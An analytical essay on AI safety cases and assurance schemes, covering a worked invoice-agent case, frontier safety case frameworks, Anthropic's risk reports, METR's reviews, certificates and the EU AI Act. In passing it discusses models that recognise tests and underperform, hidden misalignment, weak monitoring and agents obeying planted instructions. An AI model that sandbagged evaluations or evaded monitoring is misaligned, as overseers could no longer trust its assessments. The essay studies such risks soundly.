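A company that uses payment limits, approvals and monitors to control its office agent still has to explain why these measures together are enough. No table in IEC 61508 covers that combination, but the company can write a safety case, the kind of structured argument that AMLAS produces for a single learned component.

Safety cases spread because of accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under the older approach, regulators prescribed designs, and a company could follow every rule without thinking about its own hazards. With safety cases,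 the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets it. The reasoning is that the company knows its technology best and that detailed rules soon go out of date.

### What goes into a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the top claims, which state what counts as safe enough. The arguments break these into smaller claims and explain why the smaller ones, if true, would establish the larger. Evidence supports the smallest claims. The scope, or context, gives the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who may use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

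Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If the evidence were that the model failed 40 hacking exercises, the writer would still have to explain why it could not carry out an attack that the exercises did not cover.

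An engineer who needs SIL 2 can look up the recommended techniques and apply them, whereas the writer of a safety case may use any technique but has to justify it. Buhl and colleagues insist that the claim concern the outcome, so it isn't enough to show that the design follows a standard or that the testers used the best available methods. This freedom is attractive for learned models, which have no tables of proven methods. But the assessor must judge an argument instead of checking a list, and two competent assessors may disagree. Industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, but Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that they work as a way of regulating.

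A safety case can replace the method tables but still needs a target. Car makers working under ISO 26262 need a safety case, and that case includes an ASIL. Buhl and colleagues also include a numerical target in their illustration for an AI model, where the risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in 10 million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

### Paying invoices in one accounts department

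Suppose the company with 300 employees writes a safety case for one deployment of its office agent, which pays supplier invoices in the company's own accounts department. The safety case covers only a fixed model version, prompt and set of tools, and keeps the earlier limits of €500 a payment and ten payments a day. The agent can therefore make at most 2,500 payments over 250 working days. The directors will tolerate losing €12,500 a year to wrong payments, which is 25 payments at the maximum amount, or 1% of the 2,500. These figures are invented.

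| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot exceed the payment limits | Ordinary code in the accounting software enforces them, whatever the agent requests | Code review; attempts at oversized and repeated payments |
| The agent cannot change the limits or the supplier list | Only two managers can, and the agent has no access to their accounts | Check of permissions; attempted break-ins from the agent's account |
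| At most 1% of its payments are wrong (weakest step) | Next year's invoices will resemble last year's | 300 of last year's invoices, all handled correctly |
| Staff find wrong payments within five working days | Reviewers compare every payment with the order and the delivery note | A trial with planted errors |
| Nobody can change the model, prompt or tools unnoticed | The accounting software refuses payments from an unapproved version | Attempts to pay from a changed version |

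An assessor could check the claims about limits and permissions much as they would check a pressure trip. The claim about wrong payments is far weaker. By the 3/p rule, 300 trials without a wrong payment are just enough to support a limit of 1%, but only for invoices like last year's. A fraudster who takes over a supplier's email account could send ten false invoices every day, and an assessor can't estimate how often that will happen from a sample of old invoices.

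If the agent does fall for such a fraud, the weekly review has to contain the damage. But the agent can pay out €25,000 in five working days, twice what the directors will tolerate in a year. Writing down the case exposes this gap, and more testing would not close it. Halving the payment limit would, since the worst week would then cost

5 × 10 × €250 = €12,500

The weakest step would now be the review, because reviewers might miss the fraud or approve payments without reading them. This is an improvement because the company can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, but it cannot predict what fraudsters will do.

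The case covers invoices only, so the company would need another one for contract summaries.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli would class the invoice case as downstream safety, which concerns a product whose purpose and setting are known. Upstream safety concerns the model before anyone has decided how it will be used. Upstream assessors ask whether the model is a danger to society and whether people can control it, so they test whether it will help with biological weapons or deceive people. Downstream engineers ask what could go wrong in a particular hospital, car or accounts department. Answering one set of questions does not answer the other; for example, a model that knows nothing about pathogens can still pay the wrong supplier.

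Habli and colleagues find that work on safety cases for general-purpose models has dealt almost exclusively with upstream dangers. Their BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, is an attempt to join the two. It has four sub-arguments:

- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness and explains why the people affected can accept the trade-offs;
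- a system safety argument about the hazards of the whole product and the controls on them, such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight;
- an argument for any model trained for one purpose, which follows AMLAS;
- an argument for any general-purpose model, which covers its dangerous capabilities and safeguards and relies on evaluations, audits and deliberate attacks by testers.

Their example of integration is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for this during training, so an assessor can trace the hazard to the training objective.

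There is much less to trace for the invoice agent. Nobody trained its model with this company's payments in mind, and the developer's upstream argument about biological weapons is irrelevant to them. The accounts department can use little of that argument beyond a list of known weaknesses. The BIG argument usefully shows the company where it depends on the developer, but someone still has to produce the missing evidence about invoices.

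### Arguing that a model is incapable

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument for the most capable models, which developers call frontier models. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with the first. In their sketch, the work goes roughly like this:

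1. The developer lists the ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. Experts set a "red line" for each, which is the ability that the model would need.
3. The developer's staff and outside testers try to get the model to display that ability.
4. The developer adds a buffer for later improvements. The sketch allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for extra training on the order of a tenth of the original computation.
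5. If the model stays below every red line even with the buffer, the developer concludes that it cannot cause serious harm even if it tries.

This argument avoids the need to specify a domain of operation. A lorry that cannot go faster than 90 km/h will not break a limit of 100 km/h on any road, so nobody has to list the roads. Likewise, if no prompt can make a model design a dangerous pathogen, nobody has to list the products that might contain the model. Buhl and colleagues therefore allow the scope to be open-ended use by anyone with a free account. The scope must still state who has access and how, because a customer who can fine-tune the weights might add the missing ability. Habli and colleagues note that even in these arguments the model has an implicit role in a larger system, for example as a source of knowledge open to the public.

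The reasoning works only for harms that require an unusual ability, which paying the wrong invoice does not. The evidence is also indirect, since a failed attempt to elicit an ability may mean that the testers used poor prompts or that the model detected the test and underperformed. Testing also cannot confirm that the numerical target is met. By the 3/p rule, confirming a yearly limit of one in 10 million would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The safety case depends mostly on the judgment of the experts who decide where the red lines go.

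Inability arguments also expire, because each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and an old model can gain some from better tools. Buhl and colleagues require a new safety case once the buffer is used up. If the model has crossed a red line by then, the developer must argue from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

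Anthropic's reports on automated research show how quickly a safety argument can become outdated. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, objected that a staff survey cited as evidence had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields. About five months later, Anthropic had newer models. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from these mid-July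 models was still low, but they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Safe to release, or safe by design?

An aero engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with safety cases for frontier models, in which the developer typically finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none and cites that result to justify releasing it. Aerospace engineers also test, for example by simulating bird strikes, but testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept a claim of safety from tests at release without examining how the product was developed.

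Feakins and colleagues want a safety case that starts before training and ends when the developer withdraws the model. Before training, managers might consider the risks of an architecture that performs better but whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. During training, developers might change their methods to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. Feakins and colleagues also object to the UK AI Security Institute's proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect all the others.

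Supporters of frontier safety cases had partly anticipated this. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example but mentioned cases written before development and updated throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues found these passages too brief to change the overall approach. Still, a developer with a finished model has to decide what to do with it, and a safety case limited to that decision is better than none.

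Practice has moved some way towards what the critics want. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers a period instead of a release, and includes internal use and a model the company does not plan to sell. These changes address the complaint about timing better than the complaint about design, since checking for hazards every few months is still different from choosing a training method because it removes one.

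### How a complete case can still be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby worry about safety cases that have all the right parts but reach the wrong conclusion. They think AI developers tend to draw the system's boundary too narrowly, are vague about how much risk is tolerable, and lack a theory of why good test results should imply good behaviour later. In the invoice case, the only such theory is the line "next year's invoices will resemble last year's".

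Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires reviewers to search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons a step might fail. The reviewers record each one and either answer it or state the remaining doubt. For the invoice case, one defeater is that the 300 test invoices included no fraud. Another is that the reviewers in the trial knew someone had planted errors, so they read more carefully than usual.

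A safety case can become a paperwork exercise if nobody challenges it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Habli and colleagues cite the Nimrod as a warning that safety cases do little good unless their writers take the questions seriously.

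### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the fullest arguments of this kind that a developer has published. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put a similar risk at very low but not fully negligible. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company's February verdict was also "very low".

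The argument has eight main claims. In brief, Anthropic argued that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities;
- misalignment it already knows about would cause little expected harm;
- severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed;
- severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts would cause little expected harm;
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment;
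- they are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment throughout the model;
- the company has considered the right threats;
- the risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low.

Four findings support the third of these claims, drawn from earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and an assessment of how those models behave. Anthropic considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, but "very unlikely" overall. Whether the findings together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If they were fully independent and each divided the odds of hidden misalignment by three, together they would divide the odds by 3⁴, or 81. If models that recognise tests could have spoiled two of the findings in the same way, those two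 would count as one, and the factor would drop to 27. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that test recognition may be more widespread than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about an earlier report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence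 suggested.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the most damaging of these, as a small calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes the assessment 99% of the time, but a dangerous one passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%

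The model passed the assessment, but this hardly changed the reviewer's mind. If the reviewer still believes that the risk of catastrophe is low, it must be for another reason. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the models' limited capabilities, so their agreement is largely an inability argument and just as short-lived. Experience can also reassure a reviewer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents, which is a small version of a proven-in-use argument.

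The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR had much greater access for its November work on automated research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

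Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that checking safety cases should come first. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, test them in many ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. Feakins and colleagues answer a similar criticism by saying that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development. The two positions are compatible if the case is written early and revised often, but they conflict when a company writes it at the end and evaluators spend their limited time checking it line by line.

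### AI Safety Levels and SILs

Some developers also grade their models. Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It based them on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and they are unrelated to the AISLs in the Japanese guideline. A model at ASL-2 shows early signs of dangerous abilities. A model at ASL-3 could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, so it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025.

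| | SIL | ASL |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the grade | One safety function | A model and the safeguards around it |
| Starting point | A particular hazard and how often an accident is tolerable | What the model could do or help people to do |
| What the grade sets | A maximum failure rate and development methods | Protection against misuse and against theft of the weights |
| What changes it | A new hazard analysis | Signs that a model has reached a capability threshold |

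A buyer could easily misread the numbers, because a controller suitable for SIL 3 is more dependable than one suitable for SIL 1, while a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards is more dangerous than one that needs ASL-2. Neither ASL indicates how often the office agent will pay the wrong supplier.

The developer also decides what follows from an ASL. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A plant's owner can also revise a hazard analysis, but at SIL 3 and 4 an assessor from another organisation has to examine the result.

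An ASL leaves out whether a safeguard is running on all the traffic it should cover, as a failure at Anthropic shows. From May 2025 the company ran filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Constantin reports that until April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model.

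Engineers could set a reliability target for this filter, as they could for the office agent's filter on confidential files. They would have to test it periodically on every route to the model and control who can bypass it, as plant engineers do with a shutdown. The ASL establishes that the model needs a filter, and the target would specify how reliable it has to be. Setting the target is the hard part, because nobody has good figures for how often someone with the skill to build a weapon asks a model for help.

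## What do the certificates and legal duties now in force attest?

Anthropic decides for itself which AI Safety Level a model needs. A company buying an office agent will also want assurance from an outside party, and the supplier will probably offer a certificate.

### A certificate for the management

The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for the management systems of organisations that develop or use AI. CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders.

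An organisation that wants the certificate first chooses which of its activities it will cover. It assesses their risks and possible effects on people, selects controls from an annex to the standard, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it left out any others. An auditor from a certification firm then checks the documents and whether staff follow them. According to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), a practitioner's guide, the certificate lasts three years, and the auditor returns after about 12 and 24 months. A serious AI incident can prompt an extra visit. The certification firms have their own standard, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises as additional requirements to ensure they are competent and consistent.

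ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mandate specific AI controls, as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges. Suppose one supplier of office agents decides to accept one misdirected file in 1,000, and another decides to accept one in 100. If each puts a manager in charge of its figure and investigates every case, an auditor could certify both.

Buyers also need to read the certificate's scope. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. OpenAI's covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. A buyer could take this to mean that the models themselves are certified, but the auditor examined how OpenAI manages them. A developer can replace a model soon after the audit and keep the certificate.

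CEPA notes that the certificate doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude, but still sees value in an outside audit of the company. That seems fair, because a supplier with no procedure for handling incidents is riskier than one with a procedure, and a buyer can't easily check alone whether a supplier has one.

### A certificate for one agent

Sensiba, an audit firm, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. AIUC-1 is a newer standard meant to fill this gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) issues the certificates. According to Schellman, another audit firm, those who helped develop the standard included the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

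The supplier and the auditor first agree on which agent or product to assess. The auditor reviews production code, settings and logs as well as policies, and testers send the agent thousands of hostile prompts to see whether it invents facts, obeys planted instructions, uses tools unsafely or leaks data. Sensiba then sends its audit report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Different firms can do different parts of the work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, offers only the audit of operational controls. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, puts the usual duration of the process at four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the supplier must have the agent tested again at least every three months to keep it.

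AIUC-1 provides much better evidence about behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001 does, though how much better depends on the tests. Suppose the office agent withstands 3,000 hostile prompts without a failure. By the 3/p rule, this supports an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, but only for prompts drawn from the same source, and a fraudster's prompts will come from a different one. Before the certificate is issued, suppliers also repair the weaknesses that testers find. If the testers repeat their earlier prompts, a clean result mainly confirms the repairs, so they need fresh prompts to learn how the agent would handle new attacks.

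A certificate can also remain valid while the agent runs on a model that was never tested. Suppose the testers examine the agent on 1 January and 1 April, and the developer replaces the underlying model on 1 February and 1 March. The February model is then used for a month without being tested. A buyer should therefore ask which model version, tools and data the latest test covered.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). BlackLine's product is similar to the invoice agent, and the certificate gives its customers evidence that someone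 tested it with attacks and checked its controls. They would still have to measure how often it pays the wrong supplier on their own invoices.

### Grading the audit

Developers of frontier models have no comparable certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a whole company, graded by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The grade indicates how much confidence outsiders can place in the auditor's conclusions. It does not indicate how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels do, or limit how often the model may fail. An auditor could complete an AAL-2 audit and conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

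Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, but say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

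They propose auditing the company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the whole. A model can also cause harm without reaching a customer, for instance if somebody steals it or it misbehaves inside the developer's network. The auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

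The proposal also deals more directly with change than the certificates do. Because an accurate finding can become misleading within days, auditors would state the assumptions behind each one, and the finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption failed. These assumptions would play the same role as the assumptions of use in a component's safety manual. Checking them would require continuous automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases and incidents.

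AALs are only a proposal for now. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to audit them. Without these, a company that claimed an AAL would be relying on its auditor's own interpretation of the scale. METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much an auditor may have to rely on what the company tells it.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

These schemes are voluntary. The EU AI Act is not, and it treats systems and models separately.

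A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products or serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. What counts as suitable depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A conformity assessment then establishes whether the system meets these requirements.

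For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, assess only some regulated products and biometric systems. Their certificates last at most five years for products and four for biometric systems, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

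The amendment also made the provider's purpose more important. A "safety component" is now a component whose intended purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council explain that software meant only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency does not perform a safety function. A general-purpose model that runs a chemical plant for efficiency would therefore not meet the first part of the definition, but it could still meet the second if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

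Suppose the supplier's instructions for the office agent prohibit using it for recruitment. The agent is then not high-risk on the basis of recruitment, and the supplier does not have to carry out a conformity assessment. If the company still uses the agent to rank job applicants, it takes on a provider's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. But those duties do not give it the test results, training records or access to the model that it would need to do the assessment well.

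### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose to assess, so the Act gives its developer other duties. Every developer must document its model, including for companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models, those that pose systemic risk, have further duties. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must also evaluate their models, conduct adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All these duties have applied since August 2025 and continue for as long as the model is on the market, but developers receive no certificate for meeting them.

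Most of these developers can show compliance by following the Commission's Code of Practice, which largely concerns the company. One of its commitments requires a developer to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. Such a checklist resembles an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 more than a test of a component.

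Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). An evaluation by the AI Office would be direct evidence of how a model behaves, but the law sets no failure rate to test against.

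The AI Office also supervises many products that developers build on their own models. It would supervise the office agent if the model's developer sold it, whereas a national authority would supervise the same agent sold by an independent integrator. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office must also arrange the outside conformity assessment of developers' own products where the Act requires one. Such assessments will be rare because the clause excludes regulated products, which leaves mainly biometric systems and systems built into very large online platforms.

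One of the Act's rules applies whatever a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards. The rule can apply this broadly because legislators named one hazard that is harmful in any product, much as engineers name a hazard before they assign a SIL. But legislators set no tolerable failure rate, and the same approach would not work for "a wrong payment" or "a bad summary", because the harm from those depends on the product.

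### One harmonised standard

Laws such as the AI Act state requirements in general terms and leave the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks a standard against the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a provider who follows a cited standard complies with the requirements it covers.

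So far, EN 18286 is the only AI standard that gives providers a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that it became applicable on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, in support of Article 17 of the Act. Because the standard concerns how a provider organises its work, a provider can gain the presumption for its quality management without anyone having measured an error rate.

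According to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still developing the rest of the set. The pending standards should deal more directly with the product. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* lists May 2027 for the logging standard. How the standards bodies reach their decisions is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a late November request for the Commission to make that process more transparent.

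By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission compares the Code of Practice to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that the code gives no presumption of conformity. There is therefore no technical standard for a developer to meet or an assessor to certify against.

### Medical devices and a model with no medical purpose

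Medical device law has relied on intended purpose for much longer. In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Authorities infer this intention from the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. American law has a similar concept called intended use.

Two products may therefore be treated differently even if they share a model. Prof. Valmed, the medical search tool, needed approval because its maker had declared a medical purpose for it. A general chatbot whose maker warns against clinical use does not count as a medical device on this basis, even if patients ask it about their symptoms every day. If 1% of a billion weekly conversations concerned health, 10 million a week would fall outside device law.

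The rule makes sense because without it, a search engine or word processor would become a medical device whenever a doctor used one, and its maker would have to prove it safe for treatments the maker had never heard of. The rule works less well for a product that answers medical questions fluently and at length. A warning establishes what the maker intended, but a model may still give medical advice, as models did in the experiment by Weissman and colleagues.

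In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept medical devices under both device law and the AI Act, but moved machinery to its own sector's rules. From August 2028, a device built on a language model must therefore meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements if device law already requires a notified body. To limit duplication, the legislators allowed a notified body to apply once for approval under both laws, and told the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements device law already covers.

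The new codes for notified bodies include none for assessing a general-purpose model alone. A body that wants to assess a tool like Prof. Valmed would combine the code for medical devices with a technology code for generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". Another technology code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The technology codes describe what an assessor must understand, and they accompany a product or biometric code.

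### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Object assessed | Kind of evidence | Does it support a claim about behaviour in an unspecified use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Outside audit of documents and practice | No |
| AIUC-1 | One agent or product | Outside audit and adversarial tests | No, only in the tested setting |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | A frontier developer and its systems | Outside audit with confidential access | Only for the particular claims audited |
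| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A system with an intended purpose | The provider's own assessment or a notified body's | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A model and its developer's handling of risk | Documentation; for the most capable models, evaluations and adversarial tests | Only for the dangers evaluated, and without a pass mark |
| AI Act, ban on abusive images | A system that could generate them | Safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Yes, for this hazard, but without a failure rate |
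| Medical device law | A product with a medical purpose | Clinical evaluation, with a notified body for riskier devices | No |
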